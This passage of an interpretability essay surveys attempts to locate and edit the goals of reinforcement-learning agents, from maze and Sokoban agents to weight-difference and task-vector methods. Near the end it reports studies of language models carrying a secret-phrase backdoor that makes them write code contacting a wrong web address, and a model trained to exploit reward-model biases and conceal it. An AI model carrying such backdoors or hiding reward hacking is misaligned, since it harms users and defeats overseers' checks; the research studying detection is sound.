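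But a definition can be too loose to be useful. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on optimisation, notes that the 2019 definition covers processes that select among candidates but excludes control processes such as thermostats. The Sokoban agent counts as selection because it discards candidate routes before the box moves. So does a much simpler maze-solving network that FAR AI studied in 2023. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that this network learned to spread positive activation from the start and the goal, and negative activation from dead ends. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but adds that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals.

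The Sokoban agent has a harder task, with boxes to push and mistakes it can't undo, but its range of goals is also narrow. It can plan for many arrangements of boxes and targets, but the known algorithm has no obvious place to put a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from walls. The agent therefore fits the loose definition of a mesa-optimiser, but it is doubtful whether it fits the strict one. Extracting an objective requires the strict kind, which has a scoring function that can be found and read.

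### Finding the goal and missing a preference

Suppose a researcher examines the target channels and concludes that the agent's objective is to get every box onto a target. This conclusion is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the agent strongly favours a 7-square route over a 13-square one in ordinary play. A second researcher, who only watches the agent, might infer that it penalises each step. This inference predicts ordinary play well but fails in the level where the agent took the longer route.

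Their mistakes have the same source. The agent plans, but some of its preferences come from the planning procedure itself. The speed at which paths grow favours short routes, the weights for straight extension favour routes with few turns, and a slight difference in self-reinforcement favours "down" over "right" in a tie. PlaNet, the model-based agent, has a separate component for predicting reward, and a learned penalty for each step would normally be part of that component's output. A complete list of the Sokoban agent's preferences would have to include facts about how its search runs.

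This also limits what an edit to the weights could achieve. Changing the target signals, without touching the extension kernels, might be enough to send boxes to a different square. Making the agent prefer long routes would be harder, because the weights contain no step penalty whose sign could be reversed. The edit would have to change the kernels that control how paths grow or compete, and the agent needs those kernels to find any route.

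## Do maze-solving agents hold a goal that can be moved?

A goal should be easier to edit in a maze than in Sokoban, because the goal in a maze is a location. If an agent represents that location in its activations, a researcher can change those activations and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

### Cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to guide a mouse to cheese through randomly generated mazes. Each network received a picture of the maze, had no memory between moves and learned by a model-free method. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

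Nothing in training had distinguished the cheese from the corner. The researchers trained more networks with the cheese at a random spot in a square region at the top right, using a larger region for each successive network. The larger the region, the better the network did when the cheese could be anywhere, but the networks kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large. A little variety helped more in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin at the right-hand end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

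*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained with *domain randomisation*, which means training on randomly varied environments, still misgeneralised in small grid worlds. If the cheese is rarely away from the corner, an agent that ignores it loses almost no reward on average. Methods based on *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best it could have earned, concentrate training on the environments where that gap is largest. They were more robust, though not in every case.

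Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has merely lost its competence. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over possible reward functions $R$ and gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing one of them. The second averages over arbitrary policies $d$ that need not pursue a goal. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or policy was beforehand. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07.

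The test uses only the path the agent takes, so an agent with a stored rule for reaching the corner would also count as goal-directed. The researchers say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### The policy and the value function disagree

Like the Sokoban agent, these networks output move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. A researcher looking for the agent's objective might start with the reward estimate, so it matters whether both outputs generalise to the same goal.

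Langosco and colleagues checked this in CoinRun. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so the estimate seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall passable, the estimate peaked just in front of it, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

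The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but its policy learned to move right and its value function learned to favour the wall. As in Sokoban, the value output would mislead someone trying to predict the agent's moves. The researchers didn't repeat this test in the maze, so we don't know whether the policy and value outputs disagree there too.

### Retargeting the search

Finding an agent's goal would be most useful if one could then replace it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this to advanced AI systems under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find its search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

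The proposal assumes that the system has learned a concept that matches the intended target. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that many different learning systems arrive at the same concepts. The proposal also assumes that the system has developed a general-purpose search that can work towards different targets. This is a stronger requirement than being a mesa-optimiser, because a mesa-optimiser's search can pursue one objective very well and be useless for any other.

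Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail. People would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method is attractive because, if it worked, people would set the system's objective directly, so the system could not end up with one they hadn't chosen.

Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly disputed the second assumption. One argued that search takes a lot of compute, so a system might consider only ten plans and choose the best. Its behaviour would then depend mainly on how it generated those ten plans, which a new target would not change. Another gave the example of changing the chess engine Stockfish's goal to maximising the number of pawns it ever has. The search procedure could stay, but the specialised rules that make it fast all concern winning, and its tables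 of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the target, ignoring walls, can guide a search towards any square. Each side is right about some networks, depending on how specialised the network has become. The experiments with MuZero and the simulated humanoid support the commenters, because those planners did badly without learned proposals.

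### Two goals in one network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the mouse networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was placed randomly in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze, so heading for that corner brought the mouse near the cheese, but it still had to find the cheese from there.

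With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right. In a few mazes it went to neither. The researchers wanted to know whether this was random, so they collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the *decision square*. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy, using three distances:

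- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The first had the most influence, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues.

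An agent that weighs a reward against the time needed to reach it should count only steps and ignore the third distance, because cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. If cheese attracts the agent more when it is closer in the picture, the agent seems to be reacting to something in view more than calculating a route. The evidence is weak, however, because leaving this distance out reduced the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. In smaller samples from 13 networks with different training regions, the distance had no measured effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

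### Eleven channels and one edited number

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's position.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they represent the cheese's position, the replacement should have little effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent when it was not. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly by representing the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.

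The effects were small when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random position and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same position. Replacing 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than one would expect if the channels represented only the cheese's position. An average over all squares can hide large effects at a few of them.

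The researchers then tried to move the target. They chose a place in the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to 5.5, changing one number out of 32,768. In many mazes the mouse then walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese. In others it didn't respond to the edit, much as it sometimes doesn't respond to cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the direct path to each square. If the path has $t$ steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, the score is

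$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. The score is a kind of average probability per step, not a success rate. An agent that made the correct move with probability 0.7 at each step would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive by a longer route.

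The edits worked best for targets near the route from the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner. They worked less well farther from that route and in larger mazes, but on average they still made the mouse more likely to reach each target. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

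### A movable goal or a movable fact?

Changing where the mouse goes may not change its goal. Someone who reads the wrong address for a restaurant will walk to the wrong street but still want the same dinner. Similarly, the 11 channels might represent where the cheese is, while the tendency to go to cheese lies elsewhere in the network.

Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse substantially less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In most of the examples they inspected, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were invisible. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares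 of its position in the first.

If the vector represented a general appetite for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. But it didn't work for every cheese location, and adding it had no effect. A signal that cheese is at a particular location explains both results. It wouldn't apply to cheese elsewhere, and adding it would give no new information to a network that already detects the cheese. The failed addition is only weak evidence against an appetite, though, because the appetite may already have been as strong as it could get.

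Being able to move the destination doesn't show that the agent plans, either. A table that lists a move for every pair of position and goal is a stored policy, yet changing the goal it receives would redirect the agent perfectly without any search.

The mouse network isn't a literal table, but the edits would work whether the layers after the 11 channels find the way by applying learned rules about walls and openings or by searching. The mazes also make planning less necessary. They contain no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. The network never has to compare two routes to the same place, and could find the way just by blocking off dead ends.

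Nobody has traced the mouse's route-finding through its network's weights, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* did for the Sokoban agent, so it is still unknown how the network uses the cheese's position to compute the next move.

The mouse's other goal, the top-right corner, has been harder to edit. The researchers made a vector for it by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further up. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Because the corner never moved during training, the network didn't need a channel to track its position, and may have just learned to favour moves up and to the right.

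The experiments show that a network can represent a destination separately enough that editing one number changes it. This meets only part of what Wentworth's proposal requires, because the edit changed where the mouse looked for its target but not what kind of thing the target was. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* later tried to redirect an agent in Craftax and found only "goal-specific reflexes" that could be partly retargeted.

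### Looking for the cheese with probes

Arun Jose, whose post proposed comparing weights, worked with Paul Colognese in 2023 on a way to detect objectives from activations. They define an objective as the criterion an agent's internal machinery uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome. This broad definition covers both a thermostat's setting and a chess engine's evaluation function.

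Colognese and Jose also distinguish two kinds of information that such a criterion can contain. *Runtime* information concerns the current situation, such as where the cheese is in this maze. *Non-runtime* information stays the same from one maze to the next, such as that cheese is the target. They expected runtime information to be easier to detect. In these terms, editing channel 55 changes the runtime part of the mouse's objective but not the non-runtime part.

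Their first experiment used probes to predict the position of the cheese from the activations of three networks with the same design: one trained to find cheese, one trained to go to the top-right corner, and one untrained network with random weights. Only the first network needs the cheese's position for its task, so the researchers predicted that the probes would do best on its later layers. The probes did best on both its middle and later layers. They also did better than chance on the untrained network, because its layers still pass on parts of the picture.

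The second experiment added a red gem to the mazes of the cheese-finding network. Probes could locate the cheese and the mouse in the middle and later layers, but they did poorly on the gem, which is irrelevant to finding the cheese. They located the gem about as well in the untrained network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the gem was harder than the cheese to locate even in the input image. But the mouse was harder still to locate there, and probes could easily locate it in the later layers.

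Colognese and Jose had described probe scores as a stand-in for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A commenter objected that this can't be right. Let $X$ be the position of the cheese, $o$ the picture that the network receives, and $h(o)$ the activations that a layer computes from it. A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, then states that

$$I(X; h(o)) \le I(X; o).$$

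No layer can contain more information about the cheese than the picture does. If probes do better on a middle layer, that is because the network has put the same information into a form a simple classifier can use. Colognese and Jose accepted this objection and added a note to their post saying they were still looking for the right measure.

The experiments are still informative after this correction, because a network that makes the cheese's position easy to read, but not the gem's, probably uses the cheese's position and not the gem's. But the probes also found the mouse's own position, which the mouse does not pursue. An agent needs many facts to choose a move, and Colognese and Jose acknowledged that they could not yet tell an objective apart from the rest.

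### Preferences that fit on a scale

One could also give an agent many choices and check whether they are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, so an agent might learn to find a red cross, for example. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one object and then a second. The training mazes also contained distractors, which were objects that gave no reward, for all but 108 of the agents.

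The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with a new colour or shape, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. For most pairs, training had never rewarded choosing one object over the other, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

They did not. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ using the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. The probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is then

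$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the agent chooses A about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's favourite in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of pairs on average across the full set of agents.

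Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond responded more to red. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a learned value, and the value of an object is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole is valuable enough. In a simplified version, let $w$ be the list of feature values, let $\phi$ mark the features of the current goal with a 1 and all others with a 0, and let training stop when the goal's value reaches 1. Then

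$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1 - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

Suppose an agent starts with all values at 0 and trains first on a red cross, then on a red ring.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Red gains value because both goals share it. The ring ends up with half the value it would have had alone, because red already makes the new goal fairly attractive. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. In their full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. A version based only on the last stage of training predicted the agents' choices much less well. A version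 that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had only a small effect overall.

These results come from one network design, one type of task, and one training run per agent. Within those limits, they show that the agents' preferences are orderly and that retraining adds to old preferences without necessarily replacing them.

These results don't show that an agent represents these preferences as an objective. Brown and Young define preferences entirely by behaviour. The feature values are numbers in their model of the agents, and they did not look for these values inside the networks. A toy robot with a light sensor on each side can be wired so that it always turns towards the brighter side. Given any two lamps at equal distances, it will drive to the brighter one, and a list of the lamps' brightness will predict all its choices. But the robot contains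 no such list and never compares outcomes. A maze agent with a stored policy could behave the same way if crosses had a stronger effect on its moves than the colour red.

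## Can comparing weights before and after a change of reward reveal the objective?

A researcher can change an agent's reward and see which weights change, instead of guessing what the agent's objective looks like and searching the activations for it. If the agent already knows its environment well, a new objective might be the main thing it has left to learn.

### Jose's method

Arun Jose tried this on a small reinforcement-learning agent, as he describes in *Trying to isolate objectives*. The procedure has three steps.

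1. Train a network on reward A for a long time, until it has a detailed model of its environment that further training would barely alter. Call its weights $\theta_A$.
2. Train the same network on reward B, in the same environment, until it does reasonably well. B should be as unrelated to A as possible. Call the new weights $\theta_B$.
3. Take the weight difference $\Delta = \theta_B - \theta_A$ and treat it as the change in the agent's objective.

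Jose hoped for something like a heatmap showing how much each weight matters to the objective, whether the objective is in one component or spread across the network.

The method works on the planner in the five-square corridor. When the prize moves from square 5 to square 1, the weights before and after differ only in the two changed reward entries. For the agent with a table of moves, they differ in three reversed moves, none of which marks square 1 as the prize. So the method needs a computed policy, or one "generated at runtime", as Jose puts it. He thought his agent was unlikely to have one, based on theory and what he had seen in practice.

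Even a planner's weight difference can contain more than its objective. Suppose the planner learned its transition model while walking to the right, and some of its predictions about the left-hand squares are wrong. Retraining on B sends it to the left, where it corrects them, and these corrections end up in $\Delta$ along with the new reward entries. Jose lists this kind of refocusing among several possible contaminants. The network might also come to store its model of the environment more compactly, or develop a new way of reasoning partway through the second round of training.

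A commenter on Jose's post raised a further problem, using the example of a person who wants a banana. An observer might find the neurons that represent the banana, but the person wants it for some larger purpose. Changing what people are rewarded for and looking for changes in their brains could reveal many such intermediate goals. Jose replied that he was looking for the objective behind the whole chain of planning and expected intermediate goals to be harder to locate.

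The agent might also not store its objective in its weights. Jose considers agents that contain a pointer to something in the environment and get their objective from it. The weights of such an agent could stay the same while its objective changed, and he expects his method to be insufficient for these agents.

### Subtracting the difference

Jose could not read an objective directly from $\Delta$, so he tried a test of behaviour. He subtracted the difference from the agent trained on A:

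$$\theta^* = \theta_A - \Delta = 2\theta_A - \theta_B.$$

If adding $\Delta$ makes the agent seek B, subtracting it might make the agent avoid B. Subtraction would also damage whatever else had changed, and if an agent plays terribly, we can't tell whether it is avoiding B. Jose therefore briefly retrained the damaged agent on A to restore its competence, then looked for signs that it was avoiding B.

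He saw none. He concluded that he had wrongly assumed a linear relation between the weights and the reward, in which reversing a change to the weights reverses its effect.

Jose provides little evidence to assess. He published no graphs because, he said, he had plotted far too many and few were informative, though he offered to share them. He didn't name the environment, describe the network or report how many runs he made. He also admits that he did not do enough to make B unrelated to A. If the two rewards overlap, the brief retraining on A would reward the agent for some of the behaviour that the subtraction was supposed to reverse. Retraining could also have erased a real aversion while restoring the agent's competence.

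### What the subtraction can test

Even if Jose had found an agent that avoided B, this would not have shown that $\Delta$ contained an objective, as the corridor agents demonstrate. To subtract one table of moves from another, let each square hold a number that is positive if the agent prefers right and negative if it prefers left.

| Agent | Entry | Trained on A | Retrained on B | After subtraction |
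|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | Preference for right, any square | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Table of values | Step left from square 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Table of values | Step right from square 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Planner | Reward for square 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Planner | Reward for square 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

After the subtraction, all three agents walk right from every square and so avoid square 1. They already did this after training on A, because the two prizes are at opposite ends. This overlap is one reason to choose unrelated rewards. But the numbers have changed as Jose hoped. The planner's reward for square 1 is now −1, the step into square 1 has a value of −1 in the value table, and the preference for right in the table of moves is three times as strong as before.

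The table of moves passes the test as well as the planner does, even though it has a stored policy and no internal objective. It passes because its preferences are the numbers that training changes, so reversing the change reverses the preference. The test can detect a linear relation between weights and behaviour, but not planning.

### A network with two weights

A planner can also fail the test. Suppose it computes the reward for square 1 as the product of two weights, $f(w_1, w_2) = w_1 w_2$, instead of storing it as a single entry. Real networks multiply weights in a similar way whenever a signal passes through successive layers.

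Suppose training on B moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 3), which raises the reward for square 1 from 1 to 9. The difference is (2, 2). Subtracting it from the original weights gives (−1, −1), whose product is also 1, so the planner assigns square 1 the same reward as it did with the original weights. If the relation between weights and reward were linear, the subtraction would have lowered the reward by 8, to −7, and the planner would strongly avoid the square.

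The result depends on how much of the difference one subtracts. If $\lambda$ is the fraction, the reward becomes

$$(1 - 2\lambda)(1 - 2\lambda) = (1 - 2\lambda)^2.$$

| Fraction subtracted | Weights | Reward for square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

Subtracting part of the difference stops the planner from seeking square 1, but no fraction makes it avoid square 1, because a squared number can't be negative. Someone who subtracts the whole difference, as Jose did, sees no effect.

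So Jose's null result does not show that his agent had a stored policy. We would expect the same result from a planner or a stored policy with this kind of non-linearity, or from either kind of agent if the retraining wiped out the effect.

### Averaging over many rewards

Jose thought a better version of the method might still work. He proposed, but did not test, training several copies of the agent, each on a different reward B, and averaging their weight differences. He expected many of the unwanted changes to cancel out if the rewards were unrelated enough.

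With $n$ retrained copies whose weights are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, the average difference is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \;-\; \theta_A.$$

Suppose a planner in a large room starts with a reward of 1 on one square, and each of 20 copies learns to seek a different new square instead. Every copy lowers the entry for the old square by 1, but only one copy raises the entry for any given new square. The average change is therefore −1 for the old square and 0.05 for each new one. This average reveals the agent's original objective because every copy gave up that objective.

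Averaging would reduce changes that vary at random from copy to copy, but it would not remove a change that all the copies share, such as a more compact model of the room that any further training would have produced. It also has the same problem as the original method when the agent has a stored policy. All the copies lose the old responses, so the average would contain those responses with their signs reversed, and a researcher who expected to find an objective could easily mistake them for one.

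### Transplanting weights in Craftax

A later experiment changed the reward and then added part of the weight difference instead of subtracting all of it. Bush, whose team had used probes to find plans in the Sokoban agent, describes it in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and try to survive. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million parameters, and it learned by a model-free method over a billion steps.

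Bush chose Craftax because he thought it might encourage an agent to reason about goals. Many tasks in the game can only be done after others. For example, the agent needs wood to make a crafting table, and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. Fighting and navigation skills are also useful for many different goals.

Bush first looked for goals in the activations. He trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the raw observation, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the next step obvious. He then added the probes' directions to the activations, as he had done in Sokoban, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

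The tie with the baseline is weaker evidence than the failed steering. In Sokoban, the baseline probes did badly, so a good score for probes on the activations meant that the network had computed something. In Craftax, the baseline probes already did well, so probes on the activations might have scored no higher even if the network did represent its next goal. The steering failure suggests that the agent does not use these directions to choose its actions, but it could still represent its goals in a form that Bush did not test.

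He then turned to the weights. He trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single way to earn reward. There were twelve of these in all:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava

A heavy penalty on changes to the weights kept the differences small during this *fine-tuning* (further training of an already trained network). Bush then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent.

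Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully fine-tuned one. When he copied the weights for two goals at once, averaging them where they overlapped, the agent mostly pursued both.

### Goal weights or strengthened reflexes?

Bush considers the natural reading that these weights are the agent's goal. The weights might score how attractive each action is with respect to a particular goal, so that changing them gives that goal more influence.

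Bush thinks it more likely that the agent has a collection of reflexes tied to particular goals. If so, training the agent to gather coal strengthens whatever already made it mine coal on sight, and involves no long-term planning. Retargeting the search would require a common set of goal weights that could be pointed at any target, and he found none. In ordinary play, the agent already earned a reward the first time it completed each task except the two that involve placing stone, and Bush thought it might have learned to place stone because doing so helps it get around. His method therefore gives no obvious way to make the agent pursue something it never learned to do. He describes the evidence as inconclusive.

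Finding that only a few weights changed does not show that those weights store the agent's objective. A penalty on changes favours any small change that works, whether or not the agent normally keeps its goals in those weights. Changing a few weights could also redirect a stored policy. If one weight sets how strongly an agent walks towards cows and another how strongly it walks towards trees, raising the first can make the agent hunt cows even though it contains no objective.

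Bush's best evidence that the weights belong to particular goals comes from repeating the fine-tuning for each reward with five random seeds. The five sets of most-changed weights overlapped far more than five random sets would. But random sets are a weak comparison, because some weights may change easily whatever the task.

Results from language models offer some support for this alternative. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were effectively unchanged, although the training included no penalty meant to keep the changes sparse. In one comparison, two runs with different seeds shared about 60 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. The overlap also exceeded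 chance when the training data or the algorithm differed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that the pattern of changes depends on the pretrained model and is largely the same across datasets. If Bush's agent behaves similarly, some of the weights he found would change under any new reward.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap between goals followed a sensible pattern. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, for example, changed many of the same weights, and Bush points out that both require exploring, surviving and fighting. But this suggests the weights contain skills as well as goals, and a method for isolating an objective is supposed to separate the two.

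Bush succeeded where Jose had failed, but his test was less demanding. Copying all the changed weights would have reproduced the fine-tuned agent by definition, so the experiment measured how few of them were enough. Unlike Jose's subtraction, it did not require the opposite change to have the opposite effect.

### Subtraction in larger networks

Subtracting a weight difference can work, as Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original a *task vector*, $\tau$, and edited models by computing

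$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

Jose's subtraction is the case $\lambda = -1$. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered its share from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

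They chose the size of $\lambda$ by testing on held-out data, while Jose apparently tried only the full difference. In the network with two weights, the size of $\lambda$ determines whether the subtraction has any effect. They also mostly looked for a loss of ability, which is easier to produce than an aversion. In their largest image classifier, subtraction reduced average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8 to 19 per cent, but a classifier can lose the ability to read traffic signs without acquiring the aim of misreading them.

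Linearity seems to help subtraction in particular. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations, in which the output changes in proportion to the weights. Subtracting task vectors worked better in these versions, but adding them worked less well, so the arithmetic does not depend on linear behaviour alone. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that combinations of task vectors can have effects that a linear model would not predict.

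*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Jose's experiment. The experiment used a network that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot. The network had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, the researchers took the task vector of a separate network trained on that skill alone and subtracted it from the ten-skill network. They then tested all ten skills.

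| Result of subtracting one skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| The robot lost the skill and kept much of its success at the others | 5 |
| The robot kept the skill | 3 |
| The robot lost all ten skills | 2 |

In further tests, the researchers tuned the size of the subtraction for each of the five skills in the top row. The robot never succeeded at the removed skill, and its success at the other skills averaged 52 per cent of the original level, ranging from 4 to 78 per cent. Subtracting two skills at once left the robot almost unable to do anything else, even though the researchers scaled down the vectors to keep the total change about the same size.

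When Wang and colleagues retrained the robot on a removed skill, it relearned the skill quickly, so the subtraction had probably masked the skill without erasing it. They measured only success and failure, so their results do not show whether a robot that no longer opens the drawer is avoiding it or trying to open it and failing. Jose would have faced the same ambiguity if his agent had stopped collecting reward B.

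### Describing a weight difference in words

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) also trained language models to describe weight differences. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to talk about a particular topic whenever a secret code appeared. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned copy name its hidden topic. When asked about their topics, 100 new copies of one model scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

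The adapter had learned to recognise only one kind of change. It scored 1.25 on copies fine-tuned on news stories, and an adapter trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right. Because such adapters can also invent answers, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, included empty and random weight changes in training to teach their model to report when there was nothing to describe. Given 100 attempts at each new weight change, the model correctly described 2 per cent of the newly learned facts and 16 per cent of the newly learned behaviours at least once.

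In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to list the words that a weight difference affects most, and gave the list to a language model. Some of the fine-tuned networks contained a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase activates. The backdoor made them write code that contacted the wrong web address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 networks with the backdoor and only 7 of 320 without it, but it found none of 48 backdoors in adapters. When it received a list made by running the networks on a few example tasks, it caught 46 of the 47. Even the successful cases reveal only that one address replaced another, not what anyone wanted to achieve by the change.

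Only one of these experiments included a model with a known hidden objective. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a network that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. With an adapter similar to that of Goel and colleagues, the model reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never reported the purpose that connected them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. The adapter had been trained on models with one main behaviour each, so it may not have learned to report a purpose shared by several behaviours. One would also expect this result if the model had stored the 52 behaviours separately, with no objective behind them.

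### A reward from any two policies

One can always find a reward that a given policy maximises, and one can do the same for a change of policy, whatever has happened inside the agent. *PoEM* (2026) uses this fact to predict the results of training language models. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be an agent's policies before and after training, and define

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

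The new policy is then exactly optimal for an agent that maximises $r$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from its old policy.

Suppose a corridor agent on square 3 steps left with probability 0.1 after training on A and 0.9 after retraining on B. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a reward of about 2.2 for stepping left and −2.2 for stepping right. It assigns these rewards to the steps themselves and does not show that there is a prize on square 1.

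## What can be read from the weights if the policy is stored?

Even if an agent has no internal objective, its weights determine what it does in every situation. A researcher can try to recover this policy, for example as a short list of rules, and language models have recently become good at this for very small networks. Finding an objective that explains the rules is a separate task. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1990s under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*, and their main results show that a single policy fits many objectives.

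### Naming the game

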